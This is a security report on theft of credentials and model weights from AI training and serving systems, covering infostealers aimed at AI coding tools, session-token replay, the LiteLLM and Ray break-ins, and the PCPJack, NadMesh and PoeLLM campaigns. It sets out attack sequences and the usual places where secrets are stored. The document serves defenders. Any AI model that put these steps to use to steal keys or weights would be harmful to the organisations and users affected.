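# Attacks on AI training and serving infrastructure through stolen credentials and cloud Linux servers

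## What do AI training and serving systems run on, and which secrets open them?

Organisations that build AI models train them on large groups of specialised processors, store the trained models, and run them on servers that answer customers' requests. Many rent some or all of this equipment from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure, and their staff connect to it over the internet from ordinary laptops. Anyone who has the right secret can get in. The secret is usually a long random string that a program sends with each request, and anyone who copies the string can use it too.

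Thieves collect these secrets in several ways. An infostealer is malware that copies passwords, session tokens, keys and selected files from an infected machine and sends them to its operator. Criminals call the data stolen from one machine a stealer log, and often sell it or give it away. A remote code execution flaw lets an outsider run programs on a server, and those programs can search it for keys. In a supply-chain attack, the intruder tampers with software or a supplier that the victims trust, so the victims let the malicious code in themselves. The first machine is seldom the goal, so intruders move from it to other systems, usually with credentials they find on the way. This is called lateral movement.

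### From training data to a serving endpoint

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. During training, a program reads a batch of data from storage, measures how badly the model predicts it, and adjusts the weights slightly. It repeats this hundreds of thousands of times. Every so often it saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the current weights, so that training can resume from there after a crash.

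*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-source models, describes one such path in detail. Each server in the cluster has eight Nvidia H200 graphics processors (GPUs), and Slurm, a scheduler common in supercomputing centres, assigns jobs to servers. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, and a scheduled job copied the finished ones to Amazon S3, AWS's storage service, which keeps files in named stores called buckets. The largest model, with 375 billion parameters, was pre-trained for 450,000 steps, which at that rate makes about 1,800 checkpoints. The team usually kept one per 5,000 steps, or about 90. At two bytes per parameter, the weights in each would take up roughly 750 gigabytes. A company that trained a closed model this way would have dozens of copies of its most valuable file, on the cluster and in a cloud bucket, before any customer had used the model.

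Those files are easy to reach from inside the cluster. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a system with 63 servers and 504 GPUs. Its training data and checkpoints are kept in one shared store, which the servers mount like a network drive over a dedicated network. A program on any of those servers can read what the others have saved if file permissions allow it.

Later stages of training also involve serving the model. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), one group of GPU servers generates the model's attempts at a task with vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, while another group updates the weights. The second group sends the new weights to the first as training proceeds, and a framework called Ray coordinates communication between them.

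To serve customers, an inference server loads the finished weights into GPU memory and answers requests at a web address called the endpoint. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) built a modest but realistic version without a supercomputer, using eight public-cloud virtual machines with one GPU each. Other software runs alongside the endpoint, including experiment trackers, consoles for building workflows, and often an AI gateway. A gateway such as LiteLLM routes requests to many AI providers, so it holds keys for all of them. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes much of this software as young, fast-changing and often run outside hardened production environments.

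Serving probably exposes weights more than training does, for two reasons given in *CloakLM* (2026). Training tends to run on tightly controlled, purpose-built clusters, whereas serving spreads over rented processors and shared data centres. Serving also keeps the same checkpoint in place through millions of requests. The paper proposes a defence for serving, which is a motive for stressing this risk, but the reasoning is sound. The think tank RAND's study of how to secure weights (2024) counted five settings, which Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI’s intelligence* lists as training, research, internal deployment, public deployment through an API, and deployment on premises.

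### Why Linux, and why containers

Linux was already the standard system on supercomputers and rented servers before the AI boom, and the software that drives GPUs for AI matured on it. Containers were adopted because training and serving programs depend on exact versions of dozens of libraries. A container packages a program with its libraries so that it runs the same way on a test machine and on a cluster. Containers on one server share the host's Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, so they start quickly and use few resources, but they are less isolated from each other than separate virtual machines are. An intruder who breaks out of one container onto the host can often reach the others.

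Most organisations use Kubernetes to run containers across a cluster, and it also stores many of their secrets. *AI Factories* (Garcia Lopez, Barcelona Pons and colleagues, 2025) explains why Kubernetes appeals to AI teams. Supercomputers managed with tools like Slurm are fast, but their users need to know how to provision hardware and write parallel code. AI practitioners mostly know Python and cloud tools, and serving models requires capacity that grows and shrinks with demand. The paper argues for running supercomputing and cloud systems side by side on shared hardware.

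In the annual survey by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts the Kubernetes project, 66% of organisations hosting generative models used Kubernetes for some or all of their serving, while 44% of organisations did not yet run AI work on it (CNCF, 2026). The foundation has an interest in reporting high use, and its respondents probably favour its software. Overall, nearly all AI training and serving systems run Linux. Serving usually runs in containers under Kubernetes, and Slurm is still widely used for large training runs.

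### The secrets at each stage

The table follows a model from the first line of code to the endpoint.

| Stage | Secret | What it opens | Where it usually lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Provider API key | Paid use of a commercial model or other service on the owner's account | Environment variable, .env file, secret manager |
| Logging in to servers | SSH key | A session on a remote Linux machine | File in the user's home folder |
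| Releasing software | Package-publishing token | The right to publish new versions under the owner's name | Configuration file, settings of the build system |
| Preparing data, storing checkpoints | Cloud credential | Buckets, servers, databases in a cloud account | Credentials file, environment variable, instance metadata service |
| Running the cluster | Kubernetes service-account token | Whatever the cluster's rules allow that program | File inside the container |
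| Storing and sharing models | Model-registry token | Private models and datasets | File in the user's home folder, environment variable |
| Serving | Provider keys in an AI gateway | Accounts with every provider behind the gateway | The gateway's configuration, environment or database |

A service account, in the fifth row, is an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person. OpenAI advises customers to give each application a service account so that the application does not depend on an individual developer's key.

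These secrets are mostly stored in ordinary files. An environment variable is a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts, and a .env file is a plain-text list of such values in a project's folder. Both keep keys out of the source code, where colleagues or the public might read them. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* recommends environment variables for that reason, but its Linux and macOS instructions have the user write the key into a start-up file in the home folder, which leaves it readable on disk. AWS's *Location of the shared config and credentials files* describes a similar arrangement for cloud keys, with two plaintext files that AWS's tools look for on both laptops and rented servers, by default in a folder under the user's home. Hugging Face runs the best-known public registry of AI models, and its *Command Line Interface (CLI)* documents a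 command-line tool that also saves the login token to a file in the home folder.

For stronger protection in production systems, OpenAI suggests a key management service, which encrypts keys and stores them apart from the application, and Anthropic suggests the cloud provider's secret manager. With Anthropic's approach, the running program still receives the key as an environment variable, which an intruder who controls the program can usually read.

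Kubernetes has a built-in store, called Secrets, for passwords, SSH keys, registry logins and similar credentials. According to Kubernetes' documentation page *Secrets*, the cluster's database holds them unencrypted unless an administrator changes that setting. Anyone with permission to start a pod (one container or a few that run together) in a given section of the cluster can use that pod to read every Secret in the section.

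By default, Kubernetes also gives each pod a service account token. Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* notes that the default account can do almost nothing, so what an attacker can do with a stolen token depends on the permissions an administrator has added.

Rented cloud servers have another source of credentials, the instance metadata service. This is an address inside the server from which its programs can fetch the server's temporary credentials, so nobody has to store a permanent key on the machine. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* warns that services making web requests on other people's behalf, such as proxies, may pass the credentials on to them.

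These places are so standard that a thief need not know the victim's system. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a credential vault that their own company makes. To check for leaks, they searched where any competent thief would: the environment variables, 12 well-known file paths, the usual folders for mounted secrets and two cloud metadata addresses. They also point to a newer risk, which is that a key pasted into a chat with an AI agent can end up in the conversation history, the logs, the agent's memory and the code it writes, none of which was built for secrecy.

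### What a credential proves, and for how long

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that person or program may do. When a caller tries to download a file from an AWS bucket, AWS identifies the caller from the credential, then checks the policies that set which actions the caller may take, on which resources and under what conditions. The request must pass both checks, so a valid key may still fail to open a particular file.

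Credentials can also be limited by time. A long-lived key works until someone revokes it, whereas a short-lived credential expires by itself, after minutes or hours according to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*. Since version 1.22, Kubernetes has given pods tokens that expire and rotate instead of permanent ones. Build systems can avoid stored keys altogether by proving their identity at the start of each run and receiving a short-lived token in exchange, as Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes.

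A leaked key can keep working for years. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes an intruder who used AWS keys to enter a victim's systems in late 2025. Investigators suspect that the keys first leaked in 2022, in a security incident at a password-management provider. If they are right, nobody had replaced the keys for about three years.

Session tokens are also among these secrets. A session token keeps a user logged in after they enter a password and a second factor, such as a code from a phone, so anyone who has the token may be able to skip both.

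A valid stolen credential is hard to spot because servers check the credential, not who is using it. When a program presents a service-account token, the Kubernetes server checks the signature, the expiry date, whether the objects named in the token still exist, whether the token is currently valid, and whether it was meant for this service. A stolen copy passes all five checks, and the log records a successful request under the owner's name. Defenders have to rely on context, such as an unfamiliar location or an unusual volume of data, so Google Cloud advises setting alerts for sudden jumps in requests or outgoing data. Google Cloud also describes an Iran-linked group that used stolen remote-access credentials and a hidden backdoor to stay inside one victim for more than two years, and took nearly a terabyte of data.

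According to the same report, attackers got in through identity problems in 83% of the incidents in major cloud and online-software environments that Google's response teams handled in the second half of 2025. That category includes telephone scams against help desks and abuse of trusted suppliers, while stolen credentials in the narrow sense account for 21%. Google sells security services, and its cases come from clients who called for help.

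### An invented example: the laptop, the key and the bucket

Suppose a developer at a small AI company has a long-lived cloud key in the credentials file on a laptop. The key may give read access, from anywhere, to every bucket in the company's account. One bucket holds the 750 gigabytes of weights for the company's best model.

The developer installs a fake video-call program that contains an infostealer, and the credentials file goes into a stealer log. Four months later a stranger buys the log, tries the key, lists the buckets and starts a download. The copy takes ten minutes to a rented server that can sustain 10 gigabits per second, whereas it would take about 17 hours on a home connection of 100 megabits per second. The company logs the download as the developer reading a file they were entitled to read.

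If the credential had been valid for only an hour, it would have expired before the buyer used it, and authentication would have failed. But ten minutes is less than an hour, so a thief who acts at once still gets the weights. Malware that stays on the laptop may also be able to request new credentials in the developer's name for as long as the developer remains logged in.

Suppose instead that the key never expires but can read only a bucket of test results. The buyer can authenticate with it but isn't authorised to read the weights. This protection depends on what else is in the bucket. If a colleague left a more powerful key among the test results, the buyer can try that key next. If someone copied the weights there for convenience, the buyer can take them without a second key. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes taking them from additional, less secure copies.

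Alternatively, the company can leave the key's broad rights in place but restrict its use to the company's own network. The cloud provider then refuses the buyer's request because it comes from an outside address, even though the key is genuine. OpenAI offers a comparable restriction for its API keys. Network restrictions do little against a thief who still controls the laptop while it is connected to the company network, because the requests then come from an allowed address.

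### Four kinds of loss

The damage depends on which secret the thief holds. A provider API key lets the thief run models at the owner's expense. OpenAI also mentions exhausted quotas and interrupted service. The owner can stop the loss by revoking the key, and a hard spending limit set in advance caps most of it.

Cloud credentials and registry tokens may give attackers access to training sets, customers' conversations or source code, and no one can recall the copies they make. Source code often contains further keys. Google Cloud describes intruders who used stolen GitHub tokens to read private code, where they found unprotected application and database tokens.

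Control of systems means the intruder can run programs or make changes, for instance through an SSH key, a powerful service account or a publishing token. Revoking the stolen credential may not be enough, because the intruder may already have created others, added a backdoor or tampered with a package that other companies will install.

An API key for a commercial model lets its holder query the model but not read the file that contains its weights. A rival could at most use the answers to try to imitate the model. Stealing the weights requires read access to wherever they are stored. According to RAND, a thief who gets the finished weights avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power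 to run it, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) in 2024. The owner then has no key to revoke and cannot see what the model is doing.

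## How does malware on developers' computers collect AI credentials?

Real victims are more often trying to install pirated software or game cheats than a video-call program like the one in the invented example. *Tracking What Works* (Ruellan, 2026) studied 53,896 stealer logs that appeared between June and August 2025. Ruellan works at Flare, a company that monitors criminal forums and sells the results. Stealers often take a screenshot at the moment of infection, and Ruellan used a language model to infer from these logs what each victim had meant to install. The most common bait was KMS, a group of tools for activating Microsoft software without paying, with 3,049 infections. Cheats and add-ons for Grand Theft Auto came next with 2,623. The ten most common brands accounted for 34% of infections, and none was an AI tool.

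These victims are the general public, but some developers also play games on the computer they work on. Okta, which sells sign-in software, examined a batch of logs in August 2026 and describes one from a Windows machine in Israel. The user had downloaded a copy of the game Hearts of Iron IV that contained a stealer called Remus, and the log included their OpenAI and ChatGPT session data.

Other criminals target developers directly by imitating AI coding tools. EclecticIQ's *SEO poisoning campaign leverages Gemini and Claude Code impersonation to deliver infostealer* (2026) describes fake sites for Google's Gemini CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, which criminals had been pushing above the genuine sites in search results since early March. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Claude Code Page Pushes PowerShell Stealer at Devs* (2026) describes a similar campaign that used advertisements. People searching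 for how to install Claude Code clicked a sponsored result and landed on a copy of its documentation, where the installation command pointed to the attackers' server. The attackers had also put a copy of the real installer where automated scanners would look, so the scanners found nothing wrong. According to the security company Straiker, developers fall for this because they routinely copy a command from a documentation page and run it with full privileges, and there is no installer file to scan first.

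Attackers also trick other people into pasting commands. Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026) reports on 27 confirmed infostealer cases that the security company Elastic found on customers' computers. In 12 of them, the user had followed instructions on a web page to run a command, typically presented as a verification step or a fix for a fault. At one healthcare organisation, the malware was running about 16 seconds later.

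### What the malware copies

An infostealer runs with the user's own rights, so it can read most of what the user can read, including the credentials files and .env files on a developer's laptop, without exploiting a flaw in an AI product. Browser data is harder to steal. In 2024 Google introduced a form of encryption that ties Chrome's cookies to the browser, but stealer developers soon found ways around it. The stealer on the fake Claude Code page got the browser to release the key.

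AI tools have given malware more to steal. *Infostealers Have Found a New Target*, by Rubín of the antivirus company Gen Digital, lists what coding agents may leave on disk: login tokens, account details, records of recent projects and whole conversations, which can include source code, internal server names and keys that a developer pasted in. The configuration files that connect agents to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) also sometimes contain reusable keys. Rubín adds that encrypting such files offers little protection if the application unlocks them for any program the user runs.

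Infostealers also target workplace chat. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Gemini and Claude Code Sites Spread Infostealers Through SEO Poisoning* (2026) reports that the malware spread by the fake Gemini and Claude Code sites took session data from Slack, Microsoft Teams, Zoom and other programs. A stolen Slack session can give an attacker access to a company's internal channels and shared files.

### From a broad search to named files

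Early in 2026, there was little sign that criminals were looking for AI tools in particular. Hurley's *Infostealers nab 300,000 ChatGPT credentials* quotes an incident responder at IBM and a threat analyst at the security firm GuidePoint, neither of whom had seen infostealers single out AI tools.

In February Hudson Rock, a company that collects and analyses stealer logs, reported the theft of one user's files from OpenClaw, an AI assistant that runs on the user's own computer. Its chief technology officer, Alon Gal, told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, a stealer on sale since 2018. The malware had no component made for OpenClaw and instead searched for certain file types and folder names. However, Hudson Rock gives OpenClaw's folder as an example of those names, so the theft of OpenClaw files may not have been entirely accidental.

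The stolen data included a gateway token, a private key that identified the victim's device, and the assistant's notes on its owner. Hudson Rock warns that a thief could use the token to control the assistant remotely, but only if the victim's machine accepts outside connections. Hudson Rock does not report that anyone tried this.

By August a stealer called Kynx had a module just for developers' tools. Expert Insights' *Kynx Infostealer Ships With Dedicated Module for Stealing Data* (2026) lists eight targets, including Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. Rubín saw AI agents appear in another stealer's collection rules almost every day, and in 30 days counted more than 5,000 samples of CallbackBeaver, a stealer that had added Claude and Cursor as targets. Gen Digital detected two other stealers with AI targets, Amatera and Remus, on the machines of tens of thousands of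 its customers over three months. Many of these detections may have been infections that the antivirus software prevented.

Early versions of the Aoki malware took browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers, but ignored AI files. On 15 October 2026, the security company Symantec reported that newer versions look specifically for the files of Claude, ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and Copilot, and also take AWS credentials (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). On 23 October, the security company Check Point described what appears to be the same malware under the name Aokigahara. *AIコーディングのAPIキーが狙われている* (一色, 2026) explains that "Aoki" is short for this name, which appears as a string in the malware's decryption routine. Check Point found one module, "aisessions", for AI tools and another for developers' cloud, Git and SSH credentials. It could not confirm that any stolen credentials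 had been resold or reused, according to Clubic's *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s’intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude*. Symantec did not give a number of victims.

The malware's target list is weak evidence for Symantec's conclusion that criminals now value AI credentials as highly as payment cards and cryptocurrency wallets. Many stealers receive their collection rules from a server, so an operator can often target a new AI tool by adding a folder to a list, and machines already infected will start sending that tool's files. Because this takes so little effort, it makes sense to collect files that may turn out to be worth very little.

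RBC-Ukraine's *Пароль більше не потрібен* cites a count by the security company SpyCloud of more than 130,000 infections since August 2026 with WardenStealer, malware that takes tokens from Claude Code and Codex. This is the largest infection figure for a stealer with AI targets, but also the least certain. It covers all infected machines, including those with neither tool.

### Plugins that ask for the key

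Some malware steals API keys that developers enter into it themselves. Makari (2026), in *Multiple JetBrains IDE plugins caught stealing AI keys*, found at least 15 malicious plugins in the official store for JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. Makari works for Aikido, which sells software that detects such packages. The plugins provided the AI chat, code review and similar help they advertised, and needed the user's API key to call a model. When the user pasted in a key and clicked "Apply", the plugin saved it and also sent a copy, unencrypted, to the attacker's server.

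The store showed close to 70,000 downloads, but the number of stolen keys may be far smaller. Two plugins released on 9 and 10 June 2026 account for three quarters of the total, and Makari warns that sellers can easily inflate these counts. The published code also sends only 51-character keys with a particular prefix, so it would not have stolen keys in other formats. Users who paid a small fee received a working key from the same server. Makari suspects that these keys were stolen from other users.

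### Sorting and selling the logs

Infostealers upload each log as an archive, and one operator may receive thousands of them, more than anyone can read. *The new infostealer sorts its victims for you* (2026), from RSOC, a security centre at UT Austin, points out that this volume used to protect people because nobody opened most of the logs.

Criminals now use software for much of the work of searching logs of stolen data. Okta found a tool that lets buyers pick out session tokens for AI services from large collections of logs. Bee Stealer, on sale in September 2026, comes with a control panel that filters victims by country or number of passwords and labels those who use chosen websites. The seller also promises an AI-written profile of each victim. BlackFog (2026), which sells protection against data theft, obtained a log from a test machine that included this profile, but the profile was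 almost empty because the machine had no browsing history.

The Dolphin X stealer is advertised with an "AI Profiler". Varonis' *Dolphin X Stealer Targets 300+ Apps and Profiles Users with AI* (2026) says the profiler scores victims by the applications they use, the sites they visit and the software they have installed, then sends the operator a daily ranking. The malware's targets include SSH keys, .env files and the login tokens of 30 cloud command-line tools, so developers would probably rank high. But Varonis, which sells data security, examined only the operator's control panel and its network traffic, and did not run the malware on a victim's machine. UT Austin RSOC adds that nobody has reported any Dolphin X victims, and that the profiler could be a set of simple rules that the seller calls AI.

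Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists online marketplaces, Telegram channels and specialised shops as the places where logs are traded. Sellers publish some logs for free to attract subscribers, and Okta got its sample from these free logs. Okta also found a vendor that specialises in AI session tokens. Boyton and Sancho write in *From Stealers to Systems* that passwords alone are losing value as more services adopt passkeys and other phishing-resistant logins, which makes session tokens relatively more attractive.

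The time between theft and use varies widely. In Elastic's 27 cases, attackers logged in with stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after infection, long before a log would normally reach a market. Elastic investigated incidents on its customers' machines, so it would probably miss a login by someone who bought the log months later.

### How a session token gets past the second factor

After a login, the browser keeps the session token, usually in a cookie, and sends it with every later request. The service accepts the token as proof of the login, so a thief who copies the cookie into another browser can get in without entering a code. Security companies call this replaying a session.

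Okta describes browsers that criminals have built to load stolen cookies and route traffic through a proxy, a relay that can be near the victim. A nearby proxy avoids setting off a common alarm for accounts that appear in two distant places within a short time.

Replay often fails, for several reasons:

- **Expiry.** On the day Okta's sample appeared, 29% of the Anthropic tokens in it had not expired, against 94% of the Google ones.
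- **Revocation.** Some companies watch for their employees' credentials in stealer logs and end those sessions when they find them. Changing the password does not always do this.
- **Network restrictions.** As with a stolen cloud key, the service turns the thief away if the account accepts connections only from the company's own addresses.
- **Device binding.** The service can link the session to a cryptographic key on the user's device, so a copied token is useless elsewhere. Chrome 145 for Windows, released in March 2026, can do this, but each website has to support it as well.

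An access token's expiry date protects the account less if the thief also has a refresh token, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. Dataconomy quotes Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, as saying that the refresh token Codex stores on disk does not expire. Anyone who copies it could keep getting into the account until someone revokes the token.

Device binding, like network restrictions, does little against an attacker who is still on the victim's machine. In one of Elastic's cases, an attacker ran commands through the ChatGPT application on a Mac to read an internal document about the company's infrastructure and then open the user's saved passwords, without needing to move any token off the computer.

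### How many logs contain AI credentials?

Okta analyzed 5,871 folders, one per infected machine, that a Telegram channel released for free on 2 August 2026. It searched them for session cookies and counted those whose expiry date had not passed. Okta does not report trying to log in with these cookies, so some may already have stopped working. The percentages below are calculated from Okta's counts.

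| Provider | Tokens | Unexpired | Machines | Share of machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 | 71% |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 | 30% |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 | 7% |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 | 4% |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 26 | 0.4% |

Okta's conclusion that most of the machines had AI-related session tokens depends entirely on counting Google tokens. Google's sign-in covers Gmail and YouTube as well as Gemini, so a Google token doesn't show that its owner ever used AI. The Anthropic figure, 7% of machines, is more informative. OpenAI is missing from the table because its tokens have a different format. A separate search for that format found 2,937 tokens, most of them OpenAI's, but Okta doesn't say how many machines they came from.

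API keys were much rarer. Okta found 24 working keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter, so at most one machine in 245 had one. These figures come from a single free sample of logs, mostly from ordinary users, and sellers may keep their best logs for paying customers. The rate is probably higher on developers' machines, but Okta's data cannot show how much higher.

The best-known figure comes from IBM's *2026 X-Force Threat Intelligence Index* (2026), which says that criminals advertised over 300,000 sets of ChatGPT credentials in 2025. That is about one set for every 2,700 of ChatGPT's reported 800 million weekly users. An advertisement does not prove that a login works. IBM's total evidently excludes the more than 20 million accounts that one seller claimed to have in February 2025.

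IBM also looked for credentials to Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini, Perplexity and Claude. It could not count many of these because people often sign in to such services with a general Google, Microsoft or Apple account, and the stolen login does not show that it opens a chatbot. The 300,000 figure is therefore a poor basis for comparing ChatGPT with its rivals. IBM told Hurley that the volume was consistent with the year before. IBM attributes the thefts largely to stealer operators who added AI services to their targets, but a stealer that copies every saved password would have collected ChatGPT logins anyway.

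### From a chatbot login to an AI developer's servers

Malware steals ChatGPT logins from customers' computers, so a large number of stolen logins is not evidence of a breach at OpenAI. Security Arsenal's *Infostealers Targeting Claude Accounts* (2026), a second-hand account from a security company, likewise reports that a thief got into Claude accounts by using several stealers on users' machines, and that Anthropic's platform was not the source.

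Such a login would normally lead into an AI company only if its owner worked there or at one of its suppliers. The account would also have to contain something useful, such as a server key pasted into a chat, or be connected to the company's code. Attackers might also get in with a reused password. IBM warns that criminals try passwords from personal accounts on employers' systems, although two-factor authentication would often stop them.

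Other credentials in the same log are usually more dangerous to an employer.

| In the log | What it opens | Route to company systems |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot login or session | One account with its chats and uploaded files | Only through secrets in the chats or connected services |
| Provider API key | Paid use of models | None by itself |
| Coding assistant's token | The assistant's account | Possibly, through repositories the user has connected |
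| Agent's MCP configuration | Outside tools and databases | Yes, if it contains reusable keys |
| Google or Microsoft work session | Email, documents and services that share the sign-in | Possibly, including the cloud console |
| Git token | Private source code | Yes, and the code may contain more keys |
| SSH key or cloud command-line token | Servers, storage buckets or a whole cloud account | Yes, within its permissions |

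SOCRadar, a company that analyses stealer logs, calls coding agents a multiplier because they hold tokens for every repository the developer has authorised. Some setups work this way, but each token has only the permissions someone gave it, and some connections require the user to approve access again.

UT Austin RSOC gives a plausible example of the direct route. A graduate student's laptop might hold an SSH key with no passphrase, a cloud token that nobody replaced after a project ended, and a .env file with the password to a laboratory's database. Whoever buys the log of data stolen from that laptop can try to enter a computing cluster without opening the student's chatbot account.

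The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* reports that a GitHub employee installed a poisoned code editor extension, which let intruders copy 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. The attackers collected Claude Code's configuration, but they also took AWS credentials and the contents of password vaults, so the case does not show that an AI login alone would have been enough to reach the repositories.

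## How do attackers break into Linux servers that run AI software?

Attackers can also break into the servers directly, without going through the developer's laptop. A program that serves a model has to accept requests over a network, and if its owner leaves it open to the internet, anyone can send it requests. Some of these programs do not require a password, and others have a flaw that lets an outsider bypass the password check.

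Attackers can easily find open servers. Ollama, a free program for running open models on one's own hardware, has no login by default. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports that Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, lists nearly 20,000 copies that anyone can reach. It also cites a survey that found 152,137 over 362 days, a running total that includes servers that later went offline. Ollama does not accept connections from the internet by default (Tom's Hardware, *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*), so someone must have opened these servers, knowingly or not.

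### One break-in, step by step

Most of these attacks follow a similar sequence. The attacker scans the internet for exposed services, breaks into one, copies the secrets on it, uses them to reach other systems, and sets up a way to get back in. The attacker often then uses the server to attack others.

Microsoft (2026), which sells security software, recorded much of this sequence on a server running the AI gateway LiteLLM. The attackers probably got in through a flaw in the gateway, and their first programs ran inside it with its permissions. The attackers read the environment variables the gateway had received at start-up and picked out those that looked like keys, tokens or passwords. They wanted the keys for model providers, the gateway's master key and the login details for its database. Their program had three ways to send out the results, in case the network blocked one.

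Next, the attackers downloaded a program disguised as an ordinary Linux service and searched the server for other criminals' cryptocurrency miners. Mining takes a lot of computation, so it is most profitable when someone else pays for the equipment and electricity. The attackers adjusted the processor's settings to suit their own miner, then deleted their rivals' scheduled tasks so that it wouldn't have to share the processor.

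The gateway's database ran on a separate cloud service, and the attackers now had its password. They logged in and copied the keys that the gateway had issued to its users, along with its list of models, which can include the provider keys. They also added their own SSH key to a service account on the server, so they could log back in even if the company repaired the gateway.

### The LiteLLM flaw

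Microsoft did not see which flaw let the attackers in, but the evidence fits one catalogued as CVE-2026-42271. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) explains the cause. LiteLLM can connect models to outside tools through MCP, and it lets users test a connection before saving it. Some of these tools run as programs on the gateway's own machine, and for those the test request includes the command that starts the program. LiteLLM ran whatever command it received, after checking that the sender had a valid gateway key but not whether they were an administrator. Any employee with an ordinary user's key, or anyone who had stolen one, could have taken over the gateway.

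Researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai then found that attackers didn't need the key. LiteLLM handles web requests with a framework called Starlette, which had its own flaw that let callers skip authentication. Together, the two flaws let anyone who could reach a vulnerable gateway run code on it remotely.

The LiteLLM flaw became public in April 2026, and a fix came out the same month. On 8 June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal agencies two weeks to deal with it. CISA published no details of the attacks, but Microsoft's August account did, as did an October report on the PoeLLM campaign, which was still finding unpatched gateways months after the fix.

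### Services that run anyone's programs

Attackers can break into some servers without exploiting a flaw, because the software is designed to run programs that other people submit. Ray, a framework that coordinates work across AI clusters, accepted jobs over the network without checking who sent them. In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been submitting their own jobs to exposed Ray clusters since September 2023, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. The attackers installed cryptocurrency miners. The clusters also held database passwords, SSH keys, and tokens for OpenAI and Hugging Face. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that this was a vulnerability because it tells users to run Ray only inside a network they control.

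Both positions are reasonable, but the dispute left many clusters open to attack. A vulnerability scanner may not report a weakness that the software's maker disputes, and an administrator who installs every update would still be exposed. In November 2025, Oligo described a second wave of attacks, in which the malware spread from one Ray cluster to another, and counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet.

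The Koske malware, which Aqua Security described in July 2025, entered servers in a similar way, through JupyterLab. Data scientists use JupyterLab to write and run code in a browser, so an open copy lets a stranger do the same. The attackers hid part of the malware in pictures of pandas and used the servers to mine cryptocurrency.

### Three campaigns of 2026

Three campaigns from 2026 show how differently attackers use this sequence.

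SentinelLABS's *PCPJack* describes a worm (malware that spreads by itself). SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, found it on 28 April. On a server, the worm first deletes the tools of TeamPCP, a group known for poisoning software packages, and it tells its operator whether it has replaced them. SentinelLABS suspects a former member of TeamPCP but has no evidence of who wrote the worm. The team worked from code on the attacker's own server and gives no number of victims.

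NadMesh, which appeared in early July, is a botnet, a group of hijacked machines that take orders from one operator. For *NadMesh Botnet Analysis*, researchers at the Chinese security company QiAnXin XLab studied both the malware and the program that controls it. They also obtained screenshots of the operator's dashboard and observed the botnet's attacks on XLab's own sensors.

PoeLLM has the most confirmed victims of the three. Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network operator Lumen, counted more than 3,400 infected servers in the roughly six months since April, mostly in the US and Western Europe, according to Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026). About 800 servers were active per day at the botnet's peaks, according to Ankura (2026).

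| Campaign | Main ways in | What it takes | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCPJack | Exposed Docker, Redis and Ray; flaws in web software; stolen SSH keys | Cloud, email, finance, database and developer credentials | Fraud, spam, extortion or resale, as SentinelLABS infers; no mining |
| NadMesh | Mostly exposed Docker and Jenkins | AWS keys, Kubernetes tokens, lists of AI models and tools | Collecting access to other systems |
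| PoeLLM | The LiteLLM flaw; unknown for its other targets | No theft reported so far | Mining, and finding more servers |

### Finding a way in

The PCPJack worm takes lists of website names from Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose archive of web pages AI developers use as training data. It tries to exploit five known flaws in those sites' web software, including a widely exploited one called React2Shell. It also scans cloud providers' published addresses for the databases Redis and MongoDB, for Kubernetes and Ray, and for Docker, the most common software for running containers. When one address answers, the worm tries all 256 in the same block. On Ray, it submits a job that copies the credentials and installs the worm, exploiting the same weakness that ShadowRay used two years earlier.

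One of NadMesh's scripts searches Shodan for servers running Ollama, ComfyUI (an image generator) or one of several tools for building AI workflows, then moves them up the scanning queue. XLab considers this the most direct evidence that the operator is deliberately targeting AI infrastructure. It also says that AI services get the highest priority, but its own table gives those found through Shodan a priority of 20, the same as any server found vulnerable in the past day. That is below the 50 given to a full rescan of servers found vulnerable in the past week.

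The attacks XLab observed were mostly aimed at older kinds of software. Docker received 30.31% of them, and Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software, received 22.28%. The Hacker News reported from XLab's chart that attacks through MCP made up 0.78%, even though MCP comes first in the controller's list of methods. These figures count attempts at XLab's sensors, not successful break-ins. A sensor that does not look like an AI server would receive few attacks meant for one, so the chart may understate attacks on AI servers.

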